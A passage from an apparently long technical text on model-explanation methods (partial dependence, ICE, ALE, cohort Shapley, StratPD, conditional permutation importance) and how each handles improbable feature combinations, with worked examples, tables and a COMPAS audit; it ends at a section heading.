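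Qiu and colleagues multiply the classifier's predictions by the inlier scores. They tested the resulting maps by deleting the most important pixels first and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. For RISE, a method that covers random patches, the results improved by 1 to 3 percent on one image collection, ImageNet, but worsened by 13 and 29 percent on another, Pascal VOC. All the results improved on a revised test, but that test favors the method because it uses the same inlier scores. In a separate study, 39 people preferred the new maps to the originals on images that Qiu and colleagues had selected because the two maps looked different.

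Multiplying a prediction by a score also differs from giving it less weight. Yeh and Ngo divide by the sum of the weights, so an improbable point has less influence on the average. Qiu and colleagues' version of occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, multiplies the prediction for the altered image by its inlier score and subtracts the result from the original prediction. Suppose the classifier is 90 percent confident both before and after covering a patch, and the altered image has an inlier score of 0.5. Covering the patch did not change the prediction, but the patch's calculated importance is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. The importance would be even higher if the altered image were more unusual.

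## Leaving improbable points out

With fractional weights, even a very improbable point keeps some influence on the result. An analyst can instead remove such points, giving every phantom point a weight of either 1 or 0. The analyst then doesn't need to estimate how likely each point is, but still has to decide how improbable a point must be to be removed.

### Marking or cutting each curve

The mildest approach marks the doubtful points but removes nothing, leaving the reader to discount them. Goldstein and colleagues do this with dots on ICE curves, and the draft by Gerelt-Od and colleagues uses dotted lines that begin half a standard deviation from the real value.

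It is easy to forget that the dotted part of a curve describes phantom points. The draft's example plots the predicted probability of cervical cancer against age, and its caption says that the probability rises significantly between ages 40 and 50 for most women. For a 25-year-old, that rise is on the dotted part of the curve.

Hooker and Mentch let the solid part depend on the record's other features. It covers two conditional standard deviations on either side of the value that those features would lead one to expect. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional standard deviation is

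$$\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 0.44$$

The solid part is therefore about 1.7 wide. On a plot that runs from −2 to 2, cutting the curves at these limits would remove more than half of a typical curve. If the features were independent, the limits would be 4 apart and a typical curve would lose nothing. Hooker and Mentch point out that the solid lines also show how strongly the feature depends on the others.

Cutting the curves makes records harder to compare. The curve for a record whose second feature is 1 runs from 0.03 to 1.77, while the curve for a record whose second feature is −1 runs from −1.77 to −0.03. The curves share no value of the first feature, so the plot can't show whether the model would treat the two records differently at the same value.

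The mix of remaining curves also changes along the plot. About two-thirds of the curves remain at 0, 42 percent at 1 and 10 percent at 2, where all the remaining curves belong to records with a high second feature. Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging only the solid parts, because the average could attribute one feature's effect to another.

*A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) describes a tool in the commercial statistics program JMP that plots a model's predictions as the user moves a slider for each feature. Users can set it to warn them when they reach an improbable combination or to cut the curves off there.

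The second setting is especially useful when the software searches for the highest prediction, because the search can end at an impossible point. Ash and colleagues fitted a linear model of disease progression to data on diabetes patients. The combination with the highest prediction had high LDL cholesterol but low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL. They measured how unusual this combination was by its leverage, a distance from the center of the data that accounts for correlations. Its leverage was 8.62, while the highest for any training record was 0.18. With the limit switched on, the search stayed within the observed relationship between the cholesterol measurements.

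### Stopping where the density is low

A different approach estimates the joint density of the features and ends each curve where the density gets too low. Inouye, Leqi and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Curves for Black Box Models*, use this rule in a method they later called Automated Dependence Plots. The method searches for the curve on which a model behaves worst, such as the one where a loan applicant's score departs most from a steady rise or fall. Without the density limit, the search could easily settle on a region with no data, where models often behave most strangely.

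They set the limits in two steps. First, no feature may go outside its range in the training data. This would still allow a 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg, since both values occur. They therefore also fit a density model $\hat p$ to the training data and keep a point $x$ only if

$$\hat p(x) \ge \min_i \hat p(x^{(i)})$$

In other words, a point has to be at least as probable as the least probable training record.

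A simple density model is a normal distribution with the same means, variances and correlations as the data. A kernel density estimate is more flexible. It places a small bump on every record and adds up the bumps, so the density is high where records are close together. The analyst has to choose the width of the bumps, because bumps that are too narrow make the density too low in the gaps between real records, and bumps that are too wide make it too high in impossible regions.

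Inouye and colleagues tried the search on German loan applications. They trained five kinds of model and looked for each model's least steady curve among 100 randomly chosen applications. That curve was nearly steady for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, but far from steady for the other models. Test accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, because it was about 62 percent for all five.

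### Choosing the threshold

Using the least probable training record as the limit ensures that no training record is rejected, but it also lets a single record set the limit for all points. Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution to 1,000 records with two features and a correlation of 0.9, and one of the records is a typing error at (2, −2). The squared Mahalanobis distance of that point is about 80, so the rule would accept any combination of values between −2 and 2.

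The rule also becomes more lenient as the dataset grows, because larger samples contain more extreme records. In a typical sample of 1,000 records without errors, the largest squared distance is about 14.5. With 100,000 records it is about 24, so the rule keeps the whole curve from −2 to 2 for a record whose second feature is average. But a model may not learn much about the edge of a large dataset from the few records there.

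For models in general, Ash and colleagues calculate a version of the squared Mahalanobis distance for every training record and set the threshold at the mean of these distances plus three standard deviations. For two normal features, the mean and standard deviation are both 2, so the threshold is 8.

The following table compares the rules for two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9. The widths are for a record that is average on both features, on a plot that runs from −2 to 2.

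| Rule | Width of curve kept | Real records rejected | Shuffled points rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation from the real value | 1.0 | 0% | 72% |
| Two conditional standard deviations | 1.7 | 5% | 52% |
| Region containing 95% of the probability | 2.1 | 5% | 46% |
| Mean distance plus three standard deviations | 2.5 | 2% | 39% |
| Least probable of 1,000 training records | 3.3 | 0% | 24% |

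An analyst could defend any of these rules, yet the longest curve is more than three times as long as the shortest. The first rule would reject 72 percent of shuffled points even if the features were independent and every point were harmless. The other rules' rejections depend on the correlation, but many points pass one of these rules and fail another.

With yes/no features, a small change in the threshold can make the effect impossible to calculate. In the four-cell example, each rare combination holds 5 percent of the data. A threshold of 4 percent keeps all the points, so the effect of $x_1$ is still 2 instead of the correct 1. A threshold of 6 percent leaves each ICE curve with one point, which is too few to calculate an effect.

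### Rare people and hidden combinations

A density threshold can also remove the curves of real people who are merely unusual. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the squared distance can be written as

$$d^2 = x_2^2 + \frac{(x_1 - 0.9x_2)^2}{0.19}$$

Suppose $x_1$ is age and $x_2$ is weight. A patient whose weight is three standard deviations above average has a squared distance of at least 9, whatever their age. A limit of 8 therefore removes the patient's whole curve, including the real record. The doctor gets no explanation, although the patient's age may be typical for that weight. Hooker and Mentch's limits avoid this because they depend only on whether the age is plausible given the weight.

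With many features, the opposite problem arises and improbable combinations fall within the limit. The point (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20, well above the limit of 8. Adding 98 independent normal features raises the mean squared distance of real records to 100 and the standard deviation to about 14, so the limit becomes 142. The new features contribute 98 on average to the point's squared distance and the improbable pair still contributes 20, so the total is 118 and the point passes. This happens even if the analyst knows the distribution exactly.

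In practice the analyst has to estimate the distribution, and Hooker and Mentch expect such estimates to be inaccurate when there are many features. When data are scarce, Ash and colleagues shrink the estimated correlations toward zero, since some of them may have arisen by chance. This shrinkage makes the limits more lenient. If it halves a correlation of 0.9, the squared distance of (1, −1) falls from 20 to 3.6 while the limit falls only from 8 to about 7, so the point becomes acceptable.

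Ash and colleagues tested their rule on simulated data, where they knew which points were improbable. It wrongly flagged fewer than 5 percent of the acceptable points. But with 100 features and far fewer records, it caught only a small share of the improbable ones, so a point that isn't flagged may still be improbable. The results improved with more records, or with fewer underlying factors behind the 100 features. Ash and colleagues consider the rule's caution sensible, because a small dataset gives little evidence that a combination is improbable.

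### Using only real records

Cohort Shapley, a method by Mase and colleagues, avoids improbable points altogether. It explains a prediction about a person by comparing them with other people in the data, so it needs no density estimate. Mase and colleagues proposed it in 2019 and developed it further in *Variable importance without impossible data*.

The method changes what it means to reveal a feature. Ordinary Shapley calculations keep the known features and fill in the rest, which creates phantom points. Cohort Shapley instead selects the real records that are similar to the person on the known features, and averages the model's predictions for them:

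$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i \in C(S)} f(x^{(i)})$$

Here $C(S)$ is the cohort, the set of records similar to the person on every feature in $S$. When no features are known, the cohort is the whole dataset. Each new feature can only narrow it, and it never becomes empty because the person always belongs to it.

In the toy example, we can count people as similar to person A on a feature if they are within 10 years, 10 kg or 10 mmHg of A. The average predicted risk for all six people is 8.1 percent. Revealing that A is nine leaves only A and D, whose average is 0.63 percent. Revealing A's weight and blood pressure then changes nothing, because D is similar on those too. Whichever feature is revealed first gets the whole drop of about 7.5 points, so averaging over all the orders gives each feature −2.5 points.

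The calculation never requires a prediction for a 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg, but it also doesn't show which features the model uses. The three values would be equal even if the model relied on age alone. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that two closely related features can share their importance in this way, so that both look unimportant.

They illustrate the method with the three yes/no features described earlier, where every combination occurs except yes, yes, no. One function equals 1 at the missing combination and 0 everywhere else. If all eight combinations were equally common, a record with three noes would get Shapley values of −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24. Leaving out the impossible combination makes all three values zero, as they should be for a function that never varies among real records.

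Another function, $x_1 - 2x_2$, doesn't use the third feature, but that feature still gets a value of about 0.03 because the missing combination makes it informative about the other two. Whether this is a fault depends on what the attribution is for. Mase and colleagues note that telling a loan applicant to change a feature the model ignores would be bad advice. But a model that doesn't use race can still treat racial groups differently through related features, and an auditor would want to detect that.

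Mase and colleagues used cohort Shapley to audit COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so nobody outside the company can run it on improbable feature combinations, but cohort Shapley needs only the predictions COMPAS has already made. The data covered 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, and recorded whether police arrested them again within two years. The audit explained the tool's errors, defined as the actual outcome minus the prediction. On average, revealing race changed the error by −3.6 percentage points for Black defendants and +5.4 points for White defendants. Black defendants were therefore rearrested less often than predicted, and White defendants more often.

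Simply comparing the two groups' average errors, −3.5 and +5.4 points, gives almost the same result. The method adds a separate value for each defendant, and these values showed that the racial differences were much stronger among men. Mase and colleagues caution that the dataset is probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits.

Cohort Shapley also requires someone to set thresholds for who counts as similar. Raising the threshold for blood pressure from 10 to 15 mmHg adds person E to one of A's cohorts and changes the attribution for blood pressure from −2.5 to −1.8 points. Mase and colleagues accept this because people can discuss the thresholds one feature at a time and see who is being compared with whom. They cite research in similar settings that found little benefit from dividing a continuous feature into more than about five to ten groups.

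Even a few groups per feature produce many combinations. The COMPAS analysis used two races, two genders, three age groups, five ranges of prior arrests and two levels of charge, which makes 120 combinations with an average of 44 defendants in each. Ten features with five groups each would make almost 10 million, and most people would be alone in their cohort. Mase and colleagues admit that some averages may rest on very few people, but they consider these averages much more reliable than predictions for extreme or impossible inputs.

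The method also excludes possible combinations that happen to be missing from the data, although Mase and colleagues recognize that these could be useful. It treats every record in the dataset as real, so the analyst has to find any impossible ones beforehand. If a clerk had typed 70 instead of 9 for a child's age, the 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg would be in the data and could appear in other people's cohorts.

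## Why averaging predictions can credit the wrong feature

Weighting and trimming reduce the influence of improbable points, but they also change which records the analyst compares. If a curve for age averages children's records at age 9 and older people's records at age 70, it will reflect every difference between the two groups that affects the prediction, including weight and blood pressure. That is why Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the well-supported parts of ICE curves could be "strongly misleading".

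For example, if two normal features have a correlation of 0.9 and the model is $f = x_2$, every ICE curve for $x_1$ is a flat line at the height of that record's $x_2$. The PD curve is correctly flat too, because the model ignores $x_1$. But if each curve is kept only within Hooker and Mentch's limits of two conditional standard deviations, the curves remaining at $x_1 = 1$ belong to records with $x_2$ between 0.14 and 2.08, and their average height is 0.82. At $x_1 = -1$ it is −0.82. The average rises even though every curve is flat, because it is taken over different records at different values of $x_1$.

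Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, advises against this kind of averaging for the same reason. The averaging moves the result away from the PD curve and toward the average prediction for records that actually have each value of $x_1$. In this example, that average would have a slope of 0.9 when plotted against $x_1$.

### The four cells with a model that ignores $x_1$

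In the four-cell example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ in only 10 percent of records. The model is again $f = x_2$, so the correct effect of $x_1$ is 0.

Even weighting gets this right, since the average prediction is 0.5 whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1. Conditional weighting averages only over records with the given value of $x_1$. Nine in ten records with $x_1 = 1$ also have $x_2 = 1$, so the average prediction at $x_1 = 1$ is 0.9. At $x_1 = 0$ it is 0.1, so $x_1$ appears to have an effect of 0.8. Dropping the rare cells leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 1), which raises the apparent effect to 1.

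The earlier faulty model, which predicts 3 instead of 1 at (1, 0), gives the opposite ranking. The correct effect is 1, but even weighting gives 2. With conditional weights, the average at $x_1 = 1$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the error shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Dropping the rare cells removes the error.

| Weighting | Effect of $x_1$ when $f = x_2$ (correct: 0) | Effect of $x_1$ in the faulty model (correct: 1) |
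|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Rare cells dropped | 1 | 1 |

This trade-off becomes sharper as the dependence gets stronger. If the rare cells each hold 0.5 percent of the data, conditional weighting gives the faulty model a nearly perfect effect of 1.02, but gives the unused feature an effect of 0.98. Without the rare cells, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal at every point, so models that use only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ have identical curves.

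### Conditional average curves

The curve that results from conditional weighting is the conditional average curve:

$$\text{CA}(v) = E\big[f(v, X_{-j}) \mid X_j = v\big]$$

Apley calls it an M-plot, short for "marginal plot". The name is confusing because the plot uses the conditional distribution, and because some software uses the same name for PD plots. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* calls the M-plot a "local-dependence profile".

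With a continuous feature, few records have exactly the value $v$, so the analyst has to include neighboring ones. The simplest estimate averages the predictions for all records within some distance of $v$, after setting their feature to $v$. The textbook chapter also gives a smoother version, in which a record's weight falls gradually as its real value gets farther from $v$:

$$\widehat{\text{CA}}(v) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(v)\, f(v, x_{-j}^{(i)})}{\sum_i w_i(v)}, \qquad w_i(v) \propto e^{-(v - x_{ij})^2/2s^2}$$

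The weights follow a normal curve with standard deviation $s$, which the analyst chooses. For a categorical feature, records in the category get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.

The choice of $s$ determines how far the curve departs from partial dependence. In the six-person toy dataset, the two 70-year-olds have an average predicted risk of 16.45 percent. With $s$ at 10 years, the estimate at age 70 is 16.4 percent, because the 40-year-olds get only about 1 percent of full weight. With $s$ at 30 years, it is 14.3 percent. If $s$ is very large, everyone counts equally and the estimate is the partial dependence value, 11.3 percent. Reducing $s$ therefore gives improbable points less weight but lets more of the effects of other features into the curve.

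For a linear model it is easy to work out how much leaks in. If $f = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ and the two features are normal with equal variances and correlation $\rho$, the conditional average curve for $x_1$ has a slope of

$$\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the model $x_1 - 2x_2$ gives a slope of −0.8, so the curve falls even though raising $x_1$ alone always raises the prediction. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias, the error in a regression coefficient when the analyst leaves out a correlated variable that also affects the outcome.

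Apley demonstrated this mixing of effects with the decision tree fitted to outcomes of $x_1 + x_2^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ were nearly equal. The two features' conditional average curves nearly matched, and each combined both effects. The true effect of $x_1$ is a straight line, but its conditional average curve is roughly $x_1 + x_1^2$, which rises about twice as far between 0 and 1.

A conditional average curve is the right tool for some questions. A hospital that wants to know what its model predicts for its 70-year-old patients needs the average prediction for those patients, including the effects of their weight and blood pressure. But it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference between their average and the children's to age.

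### Averaging changes instead of predictions

When the analyst moves along a conditional average curve, two things change: the feature itself and the group of records. Differentiating the curve separates them:

$$\frac{d\,\text{CA}(v)}{dv} = E\!\left[\frac{\partial f(v, X_{-j})}{\partial v}\,\Big|\, X_j = v\right] + \int f(v, x_{-j})\,\frac{\partial p(x_{-j}\mid v)}{\partial v}\,dx_{-j}$$

The first term is the average change in the prediction when only feature $j$ changes. The second term is the leak, which comes from the changing mix of the other features. For $f = x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.9.

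Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves keep the first term and discard the second. Apley proposed them in 2016, and Apley and Zhu published the method in a journal in 2020. The definition adds up the average changes from the low end of the feature, $z_0$, to the value $v$:

$$\text{ALE}(v) = \int_{z_0}^{v} E\!\left[\frac{\partial f(z, X_{-j})}{\partial z}\,\Big|\, X_j = z\right]dz - c$$

The constant $c$ shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero. In practice, the analyst replaces the derivatives with differences:

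1. Divide the feature's range into $K$ intervals that each contain about the same number of records, with edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$.
2. For each record, run the model with the feature set to the upper edge of the record's interval, run it again with the lower edge, and subtract. The other features stay the same.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then subtract the constant.

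As a formula, with $n_k$ records in interval $k$ and $v$ in interval $k(v)$, this is

$$\widehat{\text{ALE}}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in(z_{k-1},z_k]}\Big[f(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)})\Big] - c$$

If the model ignores a feature, the two predictions for each record are the same. Every difference is then 0, and so is any weighted average of the differences, so the feature gets a flat curve. Yeh and Ngo's impact score has the same advantage because it also weights changes instead of predictions. Apley compares the subtraction to a paired experiment, which measures the same subjects before and after a treatment so that differences between subjects cancel out. If the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, ALE recovers each effect exactly, apart from a constant, however strongly the features depend on each other.

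Age in the toy dataset could be split into two intervals, 9 to 40 and 40 to 70. Persons A and D are at the lowest age, 9, so they go in the first interval with B and E. Raising age from 9 to 40 raises the predicted risk by 1.86 percentage points for A, 6.20 for B, 2.48 for D and 4.96 for E, an average of 3.88. Persons C and F are in the second interval, where raising age from 40 to 70 adds 6.60 and 7.50 points, an average of 7.05. The curve rises by 10.93 points in total. After centering, its values are −4.93 at age 9, −1.06 at 40 and 5.99 at 70.

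| Curve for the six people | Rise from 9 to 40 | Rise from 40 to 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 5.01 | 4.85 | 9.86 |
| Conditional average | 6.57 | 9.25 | 15.82 |
| ALE | 3.88 | 7.05 | 10.93 |

The 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg doesn't affect the ALE curve, because ALE never sets person A's age above 40. But a 40-year-old who weighs 30 kg does affect it, because the intervals are so wide.

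The improvement was large in Apley's experiments, where the intervals were much narrower. The decision tree's ALE curves were close to the true straight line for $x_1$ and the true parabola for $x_2$, unlike its PD and conditional average curves. Apley also drew ALE curves for the 50 neural networks whose PD curves were often too inaccurate to be useful, and all the ALE curves were close to the true effects. The PD and ALE curves came from the same networks, with the same mistakes in the empty corners, so the difference in accuracy came entirely from which predictions each method used.

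ALE curves also take less computation. They need two predictions per record regardless of the number of intervals, while a PD curve needs one per record for every grid value. Apley fitted 6,000 boosted trees to census data on 30,162 people to predict who earned over \$50,000. An ALE curve with 500 intervals took about 9 seconds, compared with about 9 minutes for a PD curve with 100 grid values. The curves were nearly identical, so the main benefit here was speed.

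### How short the steps have to be

Step 2 of ALE moves nearly every record to the two edges of its interval, so almost all the predictions behind an ALE curve are for phantom points. The method works only when those points are close to real records. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey for engineers, recommends ALE as a robust alternative to PD and ICE curves when inputs are correlated, but is slightly too generous in describing it as relying only on the observed data distribution.

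This is clearest for a feature with only two values, because the only possible step is from one value to the other. In the four-cell example, every step therefore starts or ends in a rare cell. ALE correctly gives 0 for $f = x_2$, but for the faulty model it gives 2, the same as partial dependence.

Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Partial Dependence through Stratification*, found the same problem with simulated body weights for 2,000 people. Half were women, half of the women were pregnant, and pregnancy added exactly 40 pounds. They trained a random forest on the data, and ALE, PD and Shapley values all estimated the effect of pregnancy at 30 pounds. About half of the comparisons involved pregnant men, for whom the forest had no data. If its predictions for women were right, the forest must have added only about 20 pounds for men.

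ALE has another difficulty with features that have several unordered categories, because it has to step through them in some order. Apley puts categories next to each other if their records are similar on the other features. Parr and Wilson object that neighboring categories can still differ greatly in meaning, so even one step may create a nonsensical record.

For a continuous feature, using more intervals shortens the steps but leaves fewer records in each average. In Apley's example with 200 records, the features run from about 0 to 1, and $x_1$ has a standard deviation of about 0.07 among records with the same $x_2$. Five equal intervals would each be 0.2 wide, nearly three of these standard deviations, so many steps would still end at improbable points. Forty intervals would each be 0.025 wide but contain five records. The averages would be noisier, and because the curve is a running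 total, an error in one interval carries into all later ones. Apley advises using far more than five intervals but gives no rule for the best number.

Giving each interval the same number of records can also make some intervals very long. In the earlier income example, if the 99 ordinary incomes are evenly spread, the last of ten intervals runs from about \$75,000 to the one income of \$5 million. To calculate the change there, ALE replaces nine people's ordinary incomes with \$5 million.

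Long intervals can capture jumps that exact derivatives miss. Suppose a model's prediction jumps at age 55 and the data include nobody between 50 and 60. The derivative is zero at every real record, so a method that uses only those derivatives would miss the jump. Hooker and Mentch raise this objection to saliency, a method based on derivatives. An ALE interval that spans the gap includes the jump, although the prediction on the far side of the gap may be an extrapolation.

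If two features are always equal, no step is short enough, because even the smallest change in one of them leaves the support. Earlier, four formulas gave exactly the same predictions for records with $x_1 = x_2$ but had different PD curves. Their ALE curves, shifted here to start at 0, differ as well:

| Model | Conditional average at −1, 0 and 1 | ALE at −1, 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + 1)\,x_2$ | 0, 0, 2 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
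| $(x_2 + 1)\,x_1$ | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0.5, 2 |
| $x_1^2 + x_1$ | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| $x_2^2 + x_2$ | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The conditional average curve is the same for all four because it uses only predictions for real combinations. For the same reason, it can't show which feature a model uses. The ALE curve can, but only because it depends on how the formula behaves just outside the data, and we can't check that behavior against the data.

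### Interactions and distant values

Most objections to ALE concern models in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Let $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The change in $f$ per unit of $x_1$ is $x_2$, and records with $x_1 = z$ have an average $x_2$ of $\rho z$. Adding up these changes gives

$$\text{ALE}(x_1) = \frac{\rho\,(x_1^2 - 1)}{2}$$

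(Apley's 2016 paper leaves out the division by 2.) The PD curve is flat at zero, while the conditional average curve is $\rho x_1^2$.

Apley argues that the U-shaped ALE curve may be more informative than the flat one. If the correlation is strongly positive, raising $x_1$ usually raises the prediction for records with a high $x_1$ and lowers it for those with a low $x_1$. But Apley thinks the debate has little practical importance, because nobody should interpret a single feature's curve alone when there is a strong interaction.

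Grömping finds this defense flawed, since it would equally excuse conditional average curves for including the effects of other features. ALE, in Grömping's view, has the same fault at the level of changes that conditional averages have at the level of predictions. Grömping illustrates it with the function

$$200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$$

where $x_1$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and $x_2$ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The PD curve for $x_2$ is a straight line with a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. At $x_2 = 40$, the ALE curve has a slope of 0.86 if the correlation is −0.9, 0.5 if it is zero and 0.14 if it is 0.9. The function is the same each time, and only the typical value of $x_1$ among records with $x_2 = 40$ has changed.

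Both curves are accurate, but they measure different averages. The ALE slope at 40 is the average effect of a small change in $x_2$ for records whose $x_2$ is near 40, and the PD slope is the average effect for all records if their $x_2$ were 40. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost always equal, predictions from $f = x_1x_2$ follow the square of their shared value. ALE attributes half of that square to each feature, and conditional averages attribute all of it to each. PD attributes none of it to either feature, so it appears only in a separate plot of the interaction. An analyst who wants to recover the coefficients of a known formula will prefer PD, but only if the model predicts well everywhere.

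That condition no longer held when Grömping replaced the formula with a random forest. The forest considered one randomly chosen feature at each split and was trained on 2,000 records with a correlation of −0.9. It explained 95.3 percent of the variance, but its PD curve for $x_2$ was almost flat. The ALE curve had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range and fell slightly toward the ends. Grömping acknowledges this success but isn't confident that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable.

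Apley extends ALE to pairs of features to show the interaction itself. The extended plot leaves out each feature's separate effect, so it is easy to misread. In the census data, the interaction plot falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as their working week goes from 35 to 80 hours. Adding the separate effect of hours gives a rise of about 0.6 in the log-odds (the scale on which the model adds up its trees), so their predicted chance of a high income is higher at 80 hours than at 35. Some parts of the plot cover combinations of age and hours that nobody in the data has.

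Even without these plots, a single ALE curve can mislead when it is read from one end to the other. Its shape near a value is informative about records near that value, but the total difference between distant values combines changes in different people. In the toy example, the curve rises by 10.93 points between ages 9 and 70, but this isn't the effect of aging 61 years on anyone. The first part of the rise comes from A, B, D and E, and the second from C and F. In the model, the same change in age would add 3.66 points for person A and 13.42 for person C.

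Grömping instead proposes dividing the records into groups by a correlated feature and drawing a separate PD curve for each group, only over the range of values in that group. Within a group, the same records contribute at every point, so a feature the model doesn't use still gets a flat line. In data on 392 cars, a random forest's predicted fuel economy fell as engine displacement increased, most steeply for the cars with the least horsepower and hardly at all for those with the most. The groups have to be narrow enough to exclude most improbable points, and dividing by one feature may not be enough when many features depend on each other.

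### StratPD, which needs no predictions

Parr and Wilson avoid phantom points by working with the recorded outcomes and not asking a model for predictions. One reason is that different models can give very different PD curves for the same data. Four models of New York apartment rents did so for the number of bathrooms. Their method, StratPD, looks for real records that are alike except for the feature under study:

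1. Fit a decision tree that predicts the outcome from all the other features. Each of its leaves then contains records that are similar on those features.
2. Within each leaf, sort the records by the feature under study and calculate the slope of the outcome between neighboring values.
3. At each value of the feature, average the slopes from all the leaves that cover it.
4. Add up the average slopes from left to right.

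StratPD resembles ALE with the roles of the features reversed. ALE groups records by the feature under study and keeps each record's other features exactly constant, but it relies on the model to predict the outcome when the feature changes. StratPD groups records by the other features and compares observed outcomes, but those features are only approximately constant within each group.

The method gives the correct effect of $x_1$ in both four-cell cases. If the outcome equals $x_1$, it rises by 1 with $x_1$ within each group of records that share the same $x_2$. If the outcome equals $x_2$, it doesn't change within either group. The method needs some records in the rare cells, because without them no group would contain both values of $x_1$. It would then return no estimate rather than a wrong one.

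In the simulated body-weight data, StratPD's version for categorical features compared pregnant women with similar women who weren't pregnant and correctly found that pregnancy added 40 pounds. For height, where each extra inch added 10 pounds, both StratPD and ALE gave straight lines. The PD curve had a kink at the height of the tallest women. Above that height, the forest had to extrapolate to pregnant women taller than any woman in the data.

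Leaf size matters as much for StratPD as interval width does for ALE. Large leaves mix records with different values of the other features, so StratPD can attribute those features' effects to the feature under study. If a single leaf held the whole four-cell dataset, an outcome equal to $x_2$ would again give $x_1$ an effect of 0.8. Small leaves may not contain two different values of the feature under study, and StratPD has to ignore the records in those leaves. The default minimum is 10 records per leaf. If two features are nearly identical, grouping by one also fixes the other, so both can appear to have no effect. Using leaves from a random forest, whose splits don't always have access to both features, reduces this problem.

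StratPD is also more exposed to noise because it has no model to smooth the outcomes. In one test, Parr and Wilson added noise about as large as the effect they were measuring, and the curves varied considerably from run to run. The method handles only numerical outcomes and one feature at a time, and it can't reveal interactions.

StratPD also describes the relationship in the data, not the behavior of a particular model. It would give $x_1$ an effect of 1 in the four-cell data whether the hospital's model was correct or predicted 3 in the rare cell. A researcher studying the outcome might prefer that, but a hospital checking its model could not use StratPD to find the error.

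## Drawing realistic replacements or retraining the model

An analyst can also avoid most improbable points by using conditional replacement. Permutation importance replaces a person's age with one drawn from everybody's ages, whereas conditional replacement draws it from the ages of people whose other features are similar.

Shuffling a feature only among similar people can also hide its importance. In the toy dataset, persons A and D have a blood pressure below 110 mmHg, B and E are between 110 and 130, and C and F are above 130. Shuffling ages only within these three groups never produces a 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg. But the two people in each group are the same age, so the shuffle changes nothing. The importance of age, which was about 5.5 points for A, B and C under a free shuffle, falls to zero, even though the model multiplies by age.

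Researchers disagree about whether giving age an attribution of zero is a mistake here. The model's predictions depend on age, but anyone who already knows a person's blood pressure group learns nothing more from their age.

### Shuffling within groups

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) introduced a grouped shuffle. A free shuffle breaks a feature's links to both the outcome and the other features, and either break can raise the error. The grouped shuffle is meant to break only the link to the outcome. The paper gives the example of hospitals where many patients have complications after surgery. These hospitals also have higher death rates, but the correlation disappears when researchers compare patients who were equally ill.

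Their method works on one tree at a time:

1. Choose the features to hold steady, such as those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature under study.
2. Find every value at which the tree splits one of those features, and extend each split across the whole dataset. The splits form a grid of cells.
3. Shuffle the feature under study within each cell, using only records that the tree did not train on.
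4. Measure the rise in the tree's error, and average it over all the trees.

The method needs no extra model because the forest's own splits define the groups. For other kinds of model, the analyst has to group the records another way.

Strobl and colleagues tested the grouped shuffle on 12 normally distributed features. Four of them had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Four independent features had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the rest had no effect. A free shuffle greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. With the grouped shuffle, the correlated features with coefficients of 5 scored about the same as their independent counterparts. Those with coefficients of 2 and 0 still scored too high, but by much less than with the free shuffle.

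Strobl and colleagues considered this an improvement because the scores followed the coefficients more closely. But an exact conditional shuffle of the true rule would have given each correlated feature a score only 13 percent as high as its independent counterpart's, because the other three features in the group predict 87 percent of its variance. The near tie suggests that the cells were too wide to preserve the correlation, that the forest still relied too heavily on the correlated features, or both.

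Narrower cells leave fewer values to shuffle. A person alone in a cell keeps their own age, so the model's prediction for them doesn't change, however much it relies on age. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, therefore call it overcautious to condition on every other feature, although Strobl and colleagues argued that conditioning too strictly does no harm in theory. Zhu and Apley add that keeping enough records in each cell may require cells so wide that the model still has to extrapolate.

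Debeer and Strobl also found problems with how the original software chose the features to hold steady. Its test for two continuous features could miss a perfect quadratic relationship, and in large samples it selected features with only trivial correlations. Their version tests for dependence between the categories that a tree's splits create, which can reveal nonlinear relationships. On a dataset with 105 variables, their version ran more than ten times as fast. The analyst can also adjust the test's threshold to hold many features steady, or few, or none. Holding none gives ordinary permutation importance.

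### Dropping or shuffling a feature and retraining

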